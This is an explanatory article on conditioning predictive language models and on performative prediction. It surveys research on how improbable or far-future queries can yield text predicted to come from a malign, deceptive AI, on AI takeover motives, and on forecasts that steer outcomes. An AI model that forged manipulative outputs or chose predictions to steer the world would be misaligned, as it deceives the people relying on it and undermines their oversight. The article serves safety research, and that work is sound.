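# Misuse of powerful predictive models by other users, and the safeguards that limit it

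## What is a predictive model, and what does it mean to query one carefully?

A predictive model is a machine-learning system trained to estimate which observation comes next, given the observations so far. Large language models, which underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, start out as predictive models that learn to continue text. With a good enough predictor, someone could describe a situation, ask what people in that situation would write, and use the answer. How safe this is depends heavily on the question, and some people will ask less carefully than others. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) points out that one team might phrase its questions with great care while a curious colleague, or a rival with an equally good model, asks whatever comes to mind.

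### Predicting what a camera will show

Hubinger and colleagues borrow their picture of prediction from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano and others. In the report's example, a camera points at a diamond in a vault, and a model learns to predict the camera's future footage from its past footage. To do this well, the model has to represent much that the camera never records, because events elsewhere, such as a thief heading to the vault, can change what the camera shows later. A good predictor therefore contains some model of the world and of how the world affects the footage. But it outputs only footage. If a thief is going to take the diamond and put a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond still there, the correct prediction is a picture of an untouched diamond.

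A language model's equivalent of a camera is the process that produces its training data. People do things, other people write about them, some of that writing reaches the internet, and the developer's software collects the pages, filters them and cuts them into the word fragments that the model trains on. No question will get something out of the model that could never have come through this process. Unlike video frames, web pages do not arrive in order, so the date of a page is another hidden fact the model has to estimate.

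Hubinger and colleagues argue that a strong language model probably needs a model of the world to continue text. They find it implausible that it only imitates one author at a time, because what a person writes depends so much on what is going on around that person. The model would represent the writer's surroundings in detail and distant events roughly. A reader of Adam Jermyn's 2022 post *Conditioning Generative Models* objected to talk of simulation altogether, since AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for protein structures, predicts the shape of a folded protein without simulating the folding. That is a fair point about mechanism, but it matters little here as long as the model's answer depends on some estimate of what sort of source would have produced the text.

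### A report from next year

Conditioning means giving the model observations to treat as true and asking what follows from them. The usual way is to type a prompt, but further training can also do it. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (James Lucassen and Evan Hubinger, 2022) describes a prompt as a request to suppose that its text appeared in the training data and to continue it accordingly.

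Suppose a user types the title page of a research report on batteries, from a named laboratory, dated next year, and lets the model carry on. The model takes the title page as an observation: a page like this came through the camera. It then works backwards to the situations that could have put the page there. Perhaps the laboratory really did publish the report, and the developer's data collection ran on into next year. Or perhaps somebody wrote a piece of speculation this year and dated it ahead. (There are other candidates, a misprinted date among them.) Each candidate source gets a weight, which depends on how likely that source was to begin with and how likely it was to yield this particular page. The text that follows is a draw from what the weighted sources would write. In symbols, with *s* standing for a possible source:

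P(text | page) = Σₛ P(text | s, page) × P(s | page), where P(s | page) is proportional to P(page | s) × P(s)

Hubinger and colleagues offer this kind of backward inference as a way to think about a predictor. We don't have to assume that the network literally does this calculation.

Suppose the model gives speculation a weight of 70% and the genuine report 30%. Seven times in ten, the user will receive a present-day writer's idea of next year's report, which may read very well but contains no real forecast. In the other three cases, the model has to estimate what the laboratory did in the intervening months, including which experiments failed and what the staff tried next, and then write the report that would have resulted. The second kind of output is the valuable one, but the user can't tell from the text which kind they have received.

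The user can shift the weights by supplying more observations. If the developer labelled every training document with its date and web address, the user can ask for a page with next year's date and the laboratory's own address. Lucassen and Hubinger imagine a prompt containing many made-up press statements, news articles and research papers from the world they want the model to predict, followed by the title of a survey covering research up to 2030. Small changes can also matter. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it produced a short essay that first denied that any single solution exists. When they put "ARC Technical Report" before the heading (ARC is the Alignment Research Center, a research group), it produced a document that claimed to present a full solution. They could not tell whether that was the best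 solution the model could produce.

The example also assumes that a model will predict next year at all. Hubinger and colleagues guessed that the models of their day mostly did not. GPT-3.5 tended to write as if from the present even when told not to. When they asked an earlier version to judge newspaper excerpts, it often rejected those dated after 2022, though it had accepted the same excerpts with earlier dates. It was also inconsistent, sometimes rejecting an article dated 2050 but accepting it when dated 2100. Newer evidence is mixed too. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) reports tests on four small open models, two base and two instruction-trained. When a sentence stated the year, the models went from favoring the past tense to favoring the present as the year advanced. When the sentence named an event without the year, they mostly favored the past tense,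 even for events later than their training data. Larger models may well do better, but putting a future date in the prompt does not guarantee that the answer is a forecast.

### Observations are all a user can supply

A user can condition a predictive model only on observations, not directly on facts such as the report being correct or no AI having helped write it. Hubinger and colleagues call this an observation conditional. Typing "no AI contributed to this report" only adds the observation that the document contains that sentence, and dishonest documents can contain it too. In the vault example, a user can ask about worlds where the camera shows a diamond, but not about worlds where the diamond is there. To target a fact, the user has to choose observations that make it likely, and these are only as reliable as they are hard to fake. Even labels with dates and web addresses are observations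 in this sense, since someone could have mislabelled the page.

What a model infers from an observation also depends on the information it already has, which the user may not know. The same input can therefore produce predictions about different worlds. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a user conditions a model on Evan Hubinger, the lead author, moving away from the San Francisco Bay Area. If the model has little information about Hubinger, it may infer that he wanted to go home to his family. If it has the information that he grew up in the Bay Area, that explanation fails, and it may infer that there was an earthquake.

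Users of ordinary language models can ask only about observations, such as what a document would say about whether the diamond is in the vault. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) aims to lift this restriction by sorting a predictor's training data before training. Most ordinary text would be recorded as a claim someone made, with details such as its source and date. Only direct measurements, executed computations, proven statements and hypotheses whose truth the model has to estimate would be written in plain factual form. A user could then ask how probable it is that the diamond is in the vault. So far, Bengio and colleagues have specified what the sorting must achieve but have no finished algorithm for it.

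### Predictors, agents and assistants

An agent chooses its outputs for their effects, whereas a predictor, in the strict sense that Hubinger and colleagues intend, gives each output because it is the most likely next observation, and does not alter one prediction to make a later one easier. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022) illustrates the difference with paperclips. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible is the standard example of an AI that does enormous damage for a trivial goal. A predictor conditioned on there being a lot of paperclips predicts a person buying them at a shop, because that is how people usually get them.

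The distinction is hard to apply because a predictor can predict agents. Given the first half of a swindler's letter, a good predictor will produce a competent swindle for the second half. The swindler's aims shape the words, although the model has no such aims. Bengio and colleagues rely on the same distinction, between forecasting what agents will do and issuing forecasts in order to influence events. Their safety argument covers a predictor that might turn out to be an agent. It explicitly excludes people who use an honest predictor to do harm, so even if it succeeded completely, others would still have to deal with malicious users.

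Hubinger and colleagues say at the outset that they are assuming the model is a predictor. A system that predicts text well might instead be a loose collection of heuristics, an agent that cares about its long-term accuracy, or, in the worst case, a deceptive agent that predicts well for now because this serves some other goal. They are optimistic mainly because prediction is a simple goal. A capable system needs a detailed model of the world anyway, and given that model, "predict the next observation" takes little extra to specify, whereas "satisfy human preferences" takes a great deal. Hubinger's later post, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, reports that purely predictive training has continued to produce predictors through substantial increases in scale. Hubinger's estimate for this threat had fallen from 5–10% to 1–5%.

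However, purely predictive training is only the first stage in making the products most people use. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses the term base model for a language model trained only this far. A base model given a question won't necessarily answer it, and if the page looks like an exam, it may well continue with more questions. To make an assistant, developers format the input as a conversation between a user and a character called the Assistant, and have the model continue the Assistant's part. One early version placed fourteen sample conversations, each with a helpful Assistant, before the user's own. At this point the system is still a predictor, but the developers have conditioned it so that the most likely continuation is a helpful reply.

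Developers then adjust the model's parameters to reinforce helpful, accurate replies and discourage harmful ones. Marks and colleagues hold that this refines the Assistant character without changing the basic arrangement, though they are unsure how complete that account is. Hubinger and colleagues were similarly unsure whether training on human ratings is one more way of conditioning a predictor or turns the predictor into something else. Only experiments can settle how well the description fits present assistants.

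### What the predictor was for

The idea grew out of a short question that Hubinger posted online. Suppose a language model remains a good model of the world whatever one conditions it on, and some prompt describes an AI called Alice whose outputs look well-intentioned. Hubinger asked whether other prompts could reveal if Alice is deceptive. Jermyn took up the question in a post, then proposed leaving Alice out and instead describing a world in which humans had solved the problem, and reading their answer. In Jermyn's example, humanity bans research on more capable machine learning in the year 2000, spends 2% of its income on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), and produces a textbook in the year 4000. The prompt ends where the book's text would begin.

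Several posts followed in the summer of 2022. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* credited the underlying strategy to a writer known as Janus. Johannes Treutlein's *Training goals for large language models* (2022) classed the approach as a kind of oracle AI, the older idea of a system that only answers questions. Lucassen and Hubinger observed that people can bring back only text from a predicted world. If its inhabitants win a political victory for AI safety, that doesn't change our world, but a manual on how they won could be useful. The 2023 paper combined this work. Its running example was producing AI safety research, and its central question was how much one could safely get from a predictor without first learning to read facts from its internals.

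### Two ways of asking

Hubinger and colleagues proposed careful conditioning, which means choosing the condition so that the most likely source of the answer is a trustworthy human and not a dangerous AI. For example, a user might ask for the technical note that a known group of researchers will publish next month, on a problem the group is already working on. Naming the group ties the answer to people whose writing the model has learned from. The short interval leaves little time for anyone to build a powerful AI that could contribute to the note. The topic also has to be modest, because a spectacular result so soon would make human authorship implausible. The user cannot stipulate that no powerful AI is involved, but can add observations that make its involvement less likely, such as news of a disaster at the factories that make advanced chips.

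Asking this way can never safely yield more than people could have produced themselves. Hubinger and colleagues put the limit at roughly what a group of very able people could do in perfect conditions over perhaps five years, and they thought that would be enough to be worth having.

Careless questions can come from inside the team that built the model. One member might, out of curiosity, ask it to predict their future great-grandchildren. Another might ask what stock prices will be on the date they plan to retire. They mean no harm, but their questions reach decades ahead and don't specify who or what will have produced the answer. Questions like these can expose the person asking to manipulation, even when the model has no aims of its own and predicts as accurately as it can.

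## How can an accurate prediction contain a manipulative message?

A predictive model with no aims of its own can still give its user a manipulative output, because the most likely author of the text it predicts may be a malign AI. The user may have asked only for a brilliant piece of research, or for a page written thirty years in the future. The swindler's letter was manipulative for a similar reason, but there the user had chosen a swindler as the author.

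Hubinger and colleagues consider a user who asks for a full solution to the AI alignment problem, published a year from now. The model again has to infer how such a page could have come to exist. Perhaps human researchers solved the problem in twelve months, which is very unlikely, or perhaps a capable AI wrote the page. A malign AI would have a reason to write something that looks like a solution, since people who trust the document may build what it describes. A good predictor has to weigh these improbable explanations against each other. If the malign AI is the most likely author, an accurate prediction will reproduce its deceptive page as nearly as the model can guess it.

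This can happen if the model assigns even a small probability to a malign AI existing now or by the date in question, even if the model has never been given any writing by one. That probability rises whenever the user supplies an observation that such an AI would make more likely. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect models to predict malign AIs before anyone has built one.

### What a superb game of chess implies

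Suppose someone conditions a model on an exceptionally strong game of chess. Hubinger and colleagues point out that in 1990, the most likely explanation for such a game was a pair of exceptional human players. By 2022, a strong enough game had almost certainly come from a computer, even if the moves were identical to those of a 1990 game. The same change happens in any field where AI overtakes people. The growing amount of AI-written text on the web also raises the chance that any given page came from an AI, whatever its quality.

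The risk of manipulation depends both on whether an AI wrote the predicted page and on whether that AI is malign. A chess engine, for example, is harmless because it picks moves to win the game, not to influence people who later read the record of it. How likely an AI capable of writing the page is to be malign depends on how AI development goes in the predicted world.

This is a problem for using a predictor to make AI safer. Its answers about the future are dangerous when malign AIs are likely to appear, which is also when people most need those answers. If malign AIs are unlikely, asking is fairly safe but less necessary. Hubinger and colleagues accept that predictive models do nothing to lower the overall risk unless some careful way of asking breaks this link between need and danger.

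### How improbable a request can be

*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* turns the argument into a rule about odds. It assumes that a malign AI, if there is one, has worked out what people will ask predictive models for and can arrange the world so that those observations appear. The observation then has a probability of about 1 if the AI exists. If it doesn't exist, the observation has only its natural probability, x, which is the chance that events would have produced it without such interference. Conditioning on the observation therefore multiplies the odds in favor of a malign AI by 1/x. If q is the weight the model gave to such an AI beforehand, the weight afterwards is

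q / (q + (1 − q)x)

If q is 1 in 10,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, then 100 of every million possible worlds that fit what the model has learned so far contain the malign AI. Suppose the user asks for something with a natural probability of 1 in 100, such as a solid advance from a laboratory that seldom makes one. All 100 worlds with the AI produce the page, but so do about 10,000 of the others, so the malign AI is behind roughly 1% of the pages. If the natural probability is 1 in 10,000, only about 100 ordinary worlds produce the page, and the chance that it is a forgery is about 50%. At 1 in 1,000,000, only about one ordinary world produces it, and the chance of forgery is about 99%.

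So q sets a floor on how low a request's probability, x, can safely go. Asking for less likely things adds little risk at first, but around x = q the answers go from mostly human to mostly forged. A single very improbable observation adds as much risk as a dozen mildly surprising ones with the same combined probability. Diligent users can run into this problem when they add observations to get a genuine report rather than somebody's speculation, because every detail that the others don't already imply lowers x. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* advises thinking through specific mechanisms when estimating how likely a plan is, but conditioning on the broadest observation that suffices.

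Both q and x are the model's estimates, and the user's may be quite different. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a user considers a nuclear war unlikely but far from impossible. The model, which predicts international politics better than the user, gives the war a much lower probability, so a request that seemed safe falls below the floor. The user could first ask the model for its probabilities of future events, but this is much harder for an altered version of the present. Uncertainty about what other AI developers have already built could also push q up, and Hubinger and colleagues think it could be quite high by the time anyone has a predictor this capable.

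A careful team might go near the floor if it expects disaster from doing nothing. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* considers such a team, which believes someone else will build a dangerous AI before anyone knows how to make one safe. The post's rule is never to condition on anything less probable than the odds of a malign AI multiplied by the odds of success by other means. If the odds of a malign AI are 1 in 10,000 and the alternative plan has even odds of working, the limit is about 1 in 10,000. If the alternative has only one chance in five, or odds of 1 to 4, the limit drops to about 1 in 40,000. Lucassen and Hubinger add that going close to the limit would take extraordinary confidence in one's own forecasts. The team would at least be taking the risk for a chance to avert disaster, while a colleague who asks an improbable question out of curiosity takes the same kind of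 risk for almost no benefit.

### How far ahead the question reaches

A stock exchange will very likely still exist and publish prices in thirty years, so asking for the stock prices on one's retirement date is not an improbable request. Here x is close to 1 and conditioning adds almost nothing to the odds, so the danger comes from how far away the date is.

Suppose, again only as an illustration, that a malign AI has a 2% chance of appearing in any given year. The chance that the predicted world contains one after t years is 1 − 0.98ᵗ, which is about 0.04% for a question about next week, 18% for ten years, and 45% for thirty years. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* contrasts predicting ten years of history, which might be fine, with predicting a thousand years, in which somebody would probably have built a malign AI.

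The 45% is the chance that the predicted world contains a malign AI. The chance that the AI wrote the answer is lower, because in many of those worlds the price list would still come from the exchange's ordinary software (leaving aside that a forecast can move the price it forecasts). How much lower depends on what the user asks to see. An AI could do little to influence anyone through a column of prices, but it could do a good deal more through a long letter from a great-grandchild to an ancestor known to own a predictive model.

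The further ahead the user looks, the less improbable an observation also has to be to tip the prediction towards a malign AI. Suppose the model already gives a 45% probability to a malign AI in the year the question is about, and that this AI would forge whatever the user asks for. Adding an observation with a natural probability of 1 in 2 raises the figure to about 62%, and adding one with a natural probability of 1 in 100 raises it to almost 99%.

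### Careful ways of asking, and what they cost

Staying close to the present keeps the second hazard small, but it also limits the user to modest requests. To get more time, Hubinger and colleagues suggest conditioning on events that would slow AI down, such as a disaster at the chip factories or a steep rise in the cost of computing. Their most extreme suggestion is a nuclear war that sets civilization back far but leaves enough safety researchers alive to continue their work. The user doesn't have to want any of these events, as long as they are plausible according to the model.

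Conditioning on these events also carries a risk. Suppose the model gives a chip-factory disaster a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening naturally, and q is 1 in 10,000. Conditioning on the disaster then raises the probability that an existing malign AI staged it to about 9%. Someone who needs thirty years of predicted research might accept that risk to avoid most of the 45%, but accepting it for a question about next week would be absurd. No future event, however drastic, can remove an AI that already exists.

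Asking about the past lowers q itself. A developer could train a model only on text from before some earlier date, when powerful AI was much less likely to exist, and use it to predict no further than the present. The model would have less training data, and users would have fewer useful questions to ask. The developer could instead keep the recent text and let users ask about an alternative past. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of conditioning on a nuclear war in 2020 when the training data runs to 2022 and shows no such war. The model might predict the alternative history, but it might also treat the document as fiction or as a record that a malign AI has tampered with. It might also treat its own existence as given and predict only pasts in which somebody goes on to build it.

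Another approach leaves AI in the predicted world and tries to make it benign. The user could condition on all the leading developers having switched to a safer method, such as whole brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain as software). But this requires someone to know of a safer method, and anyone who does could simply use it. The best reason to ask a predictor anyway is that the user can also add conditions that are scarce in the real world, such as more cooperation between developers and more thorough testing. The user could also add news reports that some method has worked, without giving the details. If the model gives the method some chance of working, the reports raise that probability. If it gives the method no chance, the same reports become evidence of a mistake or a deception. Hubinger and colleagues think this approach is more useful as a backstop, in case an attempt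 to exclude AI altogether fails.

If researchers could work on parts of a problem side by side, a user could ask many short questions about it, each covering only a few months. But the user can't give the model one answer as the starting point for the next question, because a year's research appearing overnight is much stranger than a year's research appearing in a year. This approach therefore doesn't help with work that has to be done in sequence. The risk also grows with the number of questions. If each answer has an independent chance p of coming from a malign AI, about one in every 1/p answers will, whoever asks the questions.

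The risk may not build up that fast, though. The model may be almost certain whether malign AIs exist in the worlds it is predicting, even if its users are not. In that case, the answers are either all forged or all genuine, and asking again adds little risk. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* raises the possibility that a malign AI would foresee this too and leave no trace on the internet, which could keep the model uncertain and the answers independent.

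Developers could also try to change what the model learns. Hubinger and colleagues discuss removing all AI-written text from the training data, in the hope that the model learns a camera that never records an AI's writing, even in a world full of AIs. If some AI text gets through, the training data no longer fits that camera. Even if none does, nobody knows how to control how a network generalizes from its data, and a malign AI could persuade a human to write its message. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* suggests removing whatever makes a malign AI seem likely. That would lower q, but the model would also know less about the world.

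A team could ask the model how to condition it. People are more likely to make progress on that than to solve alignment outright, so a human is a more plausible author of the answer. But the team still needs a reason to trust this first answer. The team could instead accept that the author may be malign and limit the output to, for example, mathematical proofs that a program can check. Most of what people want from a model, such as advice or a research plan, doesn't come in that form. Anyone who reads the proof is also still reading text that a malign AI may have written.

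Asking for less is probably the most practical of these measures. Hubinger and colleagues propose listing requests in order of decreasing probability, checking how good the answers are, and stopping when they no longer improve. Past that point, the user takes on more risk seeking abilities the model doesn't have. In any case, none of the other methods gets past the limit of what people could have written, because beyond it the model will predict an AI author.

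### Would a malign AI write to readers in another world?

All of this assumes that an AI that has taken over its own world would bother to fool readers in ours. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* lists several possible motives. The AI might suspect that it exists only inside somebody's prediction and can affect the outside world only through its words. It might be cooperating with similar agents elsewhere because it reasons that they will choose as it does. Or it might accept a small loss in the world it controls to gain something in worlds where it never came to exist. Lucassen and Hubinger compare this last motive to Counterfactual Mugging, a thought experiment in which someone pays after losing a coin toss because a reliable predictor would have rewarded a willing payer if the coin had landed the other way. They suggest that faking research for a thousand years would use very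 little of the resources of an AI that controls whole galaxies.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject a similar story, which they trace to Paul Christiano. In it, intelligent beings outside the observed world broadcast observations at random, hoping that some predictor is trying to explain exactly those observations, so that they can slip in a well-timed falsehood. Cohen and Hutter find the scheme impractical and its benefit to the beings extremely abstract. Their main objection is that a simpler explanation is available. Any predictor that considers this hypothesis must already be modeling what sort of world the beings would choose to broadcast. It could instead assume that the data comes from a world of that sort, which explains everything just as well without the beings. They add that if the reasoning were sound, people ought to believe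 the same about their own lives.

The objection about simplicity is a good reply to another worry that Hubinger and colleagues have, which is that the model may treat its camera as part of a simulation. Whoever ran the simulation could then make the model predict almost anything. The probability the model gives to this idea sets a second floor, which asking about the past does not lower. But the objection is much weaker against the possibility of an AI that people built on an ordinary Earth and that publishes on the ordinary internet, because this possibility requires no outside beings. Only the doubt about motive still applies in that case.

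The formula can include that doubt. Let f be the chance that a malign AI, if it exists, both wants to produce the observation and manages to. Replacing q by qf in the numerator and in the first term of the denominator gives a good approximation. If f is 1 in 100, the request that had a 50% chance of being a forgery now has a chance of about 1%, and the point at which forgery is an even bet falls to 1 in 1,000,000. Hubinger and colleagues agree that this doubt lowers the floor. They also say it is clearly not fully true that future AIs would know exactly what users will condition on, and that any gap in their knowledge helps the user.

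To lower f, a reader of *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* proposed preparing ten equally useful conditions and choosing one at random, so that a malign AI would guess right at most one time in ten. A reply explained why this may not help. Suppose four events can't happen together, each has a natural probability of 1 in 8, and the user picks one at random. The AI guesses right one time in four, which is twice the natural probability, so the odds of a malign AI double. But asking for any one of the four to happen, which has a natural probability of 1 in 2, also doubles the odds. In this example, choosing at random is no better than making the vaguer request. The person who replied called this a hunch and wanted a more rigorous proof before dropping the idea.

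### Other doubts about the argument

The odds rule covers only two explanations, a natural one and a malign one, but there are others. A textbook that claims to solve alignment could be an April Fools' joke, or the page could be a prompt someone typed to get an answer. Suppose harmless explanations like these have a probability of 1 in 1,000. For the request whose natural probability was 1 in 1,000,000, the malign AI's share then drops from 99% to about 9%, and most of the time the user receives something useless but safe. Users who want a real solution, however, will try to exclude the harmless explanations. Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding news coverage or cryptographically signed endorsements from researchers. If a malign AI could forge those too, excluding the harmless explanations makes the malign one the most likely again.

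They also mention that the danger would be smaller if the model took a surprisingly good piece of research as a sign that the whole field is further along in the predicted world. The research would then be less strange in that world than it looks in ours, and the model would have less reason to suspect an AI.

A model far less capable than the AI it is imitating will imitate it badly. Cohen and Hutter similarly argue that a human author can write a story in which an AI conquers the world but can't supply a plan that would really work, and neither can a model imitating that author. This seems right, but a manipulative output only needs to mislead its reader. Hubinger and colleagues consider taking advice from a human researcher who is doing their best to behave exactly as a malign superintelligence would. Taking that advice would be very unwise, even though the researcher is only human.

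In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger expects models to get better at imitating misbehaving AIs. The misbehaving characters that developers have found in their models so far mostly resemble AIs from fiction, including their blackmail and other melodrama. A more capable model could instead imitate its best guess at how a real superintelligent AI would act, and that character would be much better at hiding its intentions.

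Cohen and Hutter also give a simpler argument for optimism. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did, so a system that took control and let everyone die would be a very poor imitation of a human. This argument is strong for a system trained on records of what humans do, but weaker for one trained on the web, where the author of the next page may be an AI. It also gives some support to careful conditioning, which aims to make the model predict human authors.

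Hubinger and colleagues assume for most of their analysis that reading a single forged answer is fatal, and *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* has its users lose immediately. This assumption is reasonable as a worst case for planning, but it is the hardest to accept literally. It is difficult to believe that one share price, or a weak model's clumsy imitation, could be fatal. Hubinger and colleagues themselves wonder whether an early model's poor attempt at imitating a deceptive superintelligence might serve as a useful warning, which it could hardly do if reading it were fatal. The assumption is more plausible for a long technical document that people then build from. If most forged answers do limited harm, a 1% chance of forgery is still a reason for care, but the chance of catastrophe is lower than 1%.

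Few people have debated this in print. Rubi Hudson, a co-author of the 2023 paper, wrote in *The Case for Predictive Models* (2024) that reactions had been mostly positive but there had been little discussion, and that most of the paper's authors had moved on to other work. Hudson remained optimistic but took seriously the criticism that a model good at predicting the real world may need extra training before it can predict hypothetical worlds.

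In the comments, one reader called the safety proposal "extremely dubious", largely because it is hard to know which condition a prompt sets. Rewording a prompt until the answers look better reveals little about who the predicted author is. If careful users can't tell which condition they have set, careless users can't either. Another reader still regarded a predictor that predicts a deceptive AI as a huge problem. The two readers may both be right, since someone can doubt the proposal and still worry about the danger it is meant to address.

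## Can a prediction cause the outcome it predicts?

Asking a predictive model for a share price can go wrong even if no malign AI influences the answer. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a model that has learned from past prices and news articles. Its users ask what a stock will cost in a year and trade on the answer. If the model forecasts a fall, the users sell, their selling pushes the price down, and the forecast comes true. This is a self-fulfilling prediction, one that comes true partly because people act on it. It can happen even if the users aren't gullible and would all prefer the price to stay up, because any one of them who expects a fall does better by selling.

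Markets can react to scenarios about the future. In February 2026, Citrini Research published a fictional market report from June 2028, in which AI agents replace workers, spending dries up and the financial system collapses. According to City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off*, Citrini labelled it a "scenario, not a prediction", but the Dow Jones index still fell 821.9 points, or 1.7%, on the Monday after it spread. Semafor's *Viral AI thought experiment drives tech sell-off* (2026) attributed the sell-off to the scenario but also named uncertainty over tariffs as a factor, so it is hard to say how much of the fall Citrini caused. The fall was also far smaller than the collapse the report described.

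Researchers call the general phenomenon performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, includes self-defeating forecasts. For example, an automated credit check may stop working once customers rearrange their finances to suit it.

### Two accurate answers to one question

A fixed point is a prediction that remains correct after people read it. If f(p) is the real probability of an event after someone publishes the estimate p, then p is a fixed point when f(p) = p.

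Suppose a newspaper publishes a model's estimate of the chance of a run on a bank. If the estimate is below 50%, depositors stay calm and the real chance is 10%. If it is 50% or more, they hurry to withdraw their money and the real chance is 90%. An estimate of 30% would be inaccurate if published, because the real chance would then be 10%. Either 10% or 90% would be accurate if published, but depositors are better off if the newspaper publishes 10%.

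Neither forecast is more accurate than the other. A common measure of error is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0. Publishing 10% gives an expected error of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. Publishing 90% gives 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9², which is also 0.09.

The bank example comes from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, where the depositors react more smoothly and there are fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. By their formula, publishing 50% produces a real chance of 47.6%, and publishing 70% produces 71.8%. A newspaper that kept correcting its estimate would end up at 10% if it started anywhere below 60%, and at 90% if it started anywhere above. Oesterheld and colleagues think that training a model by repeated correction could be safer than rewarding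 it for the final score, because the training then doesn't favor one fixed point over another for a purpose. A bank run may still happen, depending on where the corrections started.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues that choosing among fixed points, the predictions that would be correct if announced, is itself an act. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks for her start-up's chance of success, and her investors also read the answer. Because 10%, 80% and 90% would each be correct if announced, the system makes a decision about her company when it reports one of them, and her question gives it no basis for that decision.

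### The pull towards whatever is easy to predict

The two predictions about the bank scored equally well only because 10% and 90% are equally far from certainty. Suppose instead that a panic, once it starts, makes a run 98% likely. Publishing 98% then has an expected error of about 0.02, against 0.09 for publishing 10%. A predictor rewarded for accuracy will do better by predicting the run, because the outcome is easier to forecast in a panic than in a calm week. This is true even if the predictor has no goal of harming the depositors and is not imitating a malign AI.

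Hubinger and colleagues give an extreme example of this when they note that live humans are harder to predict than dead ones. If people refused to carry out plans with visibly catastrophic forecasts, that would rule out some bad fixed points. But the remaining ones would only have to look good to readers, who are poor judges of a complicated and distant future. In a bank run, even recognizing the outcome as bad doesn't help much, because each depositor still has a reason to withdraw before the others.

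The best-scoring forecast may not be a fixed point. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. If the forecast is 90%, these patients get the extra care and their risk falls to 20%. If the forecast is 20%, they don't get it and their risk is 90%, so no forecast stays correct. The forecast with the smallest expected error is exactly 70%, which is just low enough that the unit withholds the extra care and the patients face the 90% risk.

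Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point. They also simulated 948 random ways the probabilities of five outcomes might respond to a forecast. The best-scoring forecast was, on average, a straight-line distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities. These were toy models, but they suggest that a forecast can both influence its readers and be noticeably wrong.

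It is less clear that real models would behave like this. Even a predictor that never adjusts one answer to make the next one easier could choose an answer for its effect on the outcome it is predicting. Training on old text doesn't show whether a model would do this, since its forecasts never influenced that text. Hubinger and colleagues therefore treat it as a question of how the model generalizes. Hudson lists more direct routes to this behavior, such as a model that searches for the answer with the best expected score, or economic competition that favors models whose forecasts come true. A company might also simply keep whichever version of a model makes fewer errors after release. Bengio and colleagues warn that selecting models this way would create pressure to steer the world.

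### What other users change

One depositor who asks a model in private can't start a bank run. Suppose some depositors follow a published forecast, and an alarming one raises the chance of a run in proportion to their share, from 10% if nobody follows it to 90% if everyone does. If a quarter follow it, publishing 90% produces a real chance of only 10% + ¼ × 80% = 30%, so the forecast is wrong and 10% is the only fixed point. If three quarters follow it, publishing 70% produces a real chance of 70%, so the forecast is right. In this example, the bad fixed point appears once half the depositors act on the forecast. A careful user can't prevent that, because it depends on how everyone else responds. It could also happen without a newspaper, if thousands of people ask the same model the same question and get similar answers.

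When several parties have good predictors, each predictor has to account for the others' predictions. Next year's share price depends on the predictions rival firms' models give their clients, and those models have to estimate the first model's output. Hubinger and colleagues consider a model that follows this regress for a few rounds and then falls back on a starting guess about the other models. This isn't necessarily dangerous, but nobody knows what the guess would be. A model might instead search for a prediction consistent with all the others. If the models had similar training, each could treat the others' predictions as near copies of its own, and the most accurate prediction might then be one that comes true because all the models make it.

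Keeping a forecast secret is therefore only a partial defense. A rival may use its own model to approximate the forecast, and the rival's clients may trade on the result.

### Asking what would happen if nobody read the answer

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes the counterfactual oracle, a question-answering system that is rewarded only for answers nobody reads. On a small, random fraction of questions, the answer stays hidden, and an automatic system rewards the oracle based on how well the answer matches what happens. On all other questions, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero before they read its answer. The oracle therefore has nothing to gain by influencing the operators, and its best policy is to report what it would expect to happen if the answer stayed hidden.

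One experiment used a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. If investors saw a forecast, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would otherwise have earned 6, the network's forecast of 6 is correct if it stays hidden, but if investors read it, the company earns 7.8. A published forecast would have to be 10.5 to be correct, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. As training went on, the network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on public ones.

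Heitzig objects that such an answer describes the wrong world, because people who ask a question know they will read the reply. The objection is fair for the stock query, though weaker when the user wants a baseline or when publication would hardly change the outcome. The design removes the reward for steering readers, but readers can still react to the prediction.

A second oracle can undo the protection gained by hiding the first one's answer. If the first oracle predicts that its operators will respond to a hidden answer by putting the same question to another oracle, it will forecast a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. Armstrong and O'Rorke say that operators mustn't ask again. Operators can follow this rule, but they can't impose it on a competitor with an equally good model.

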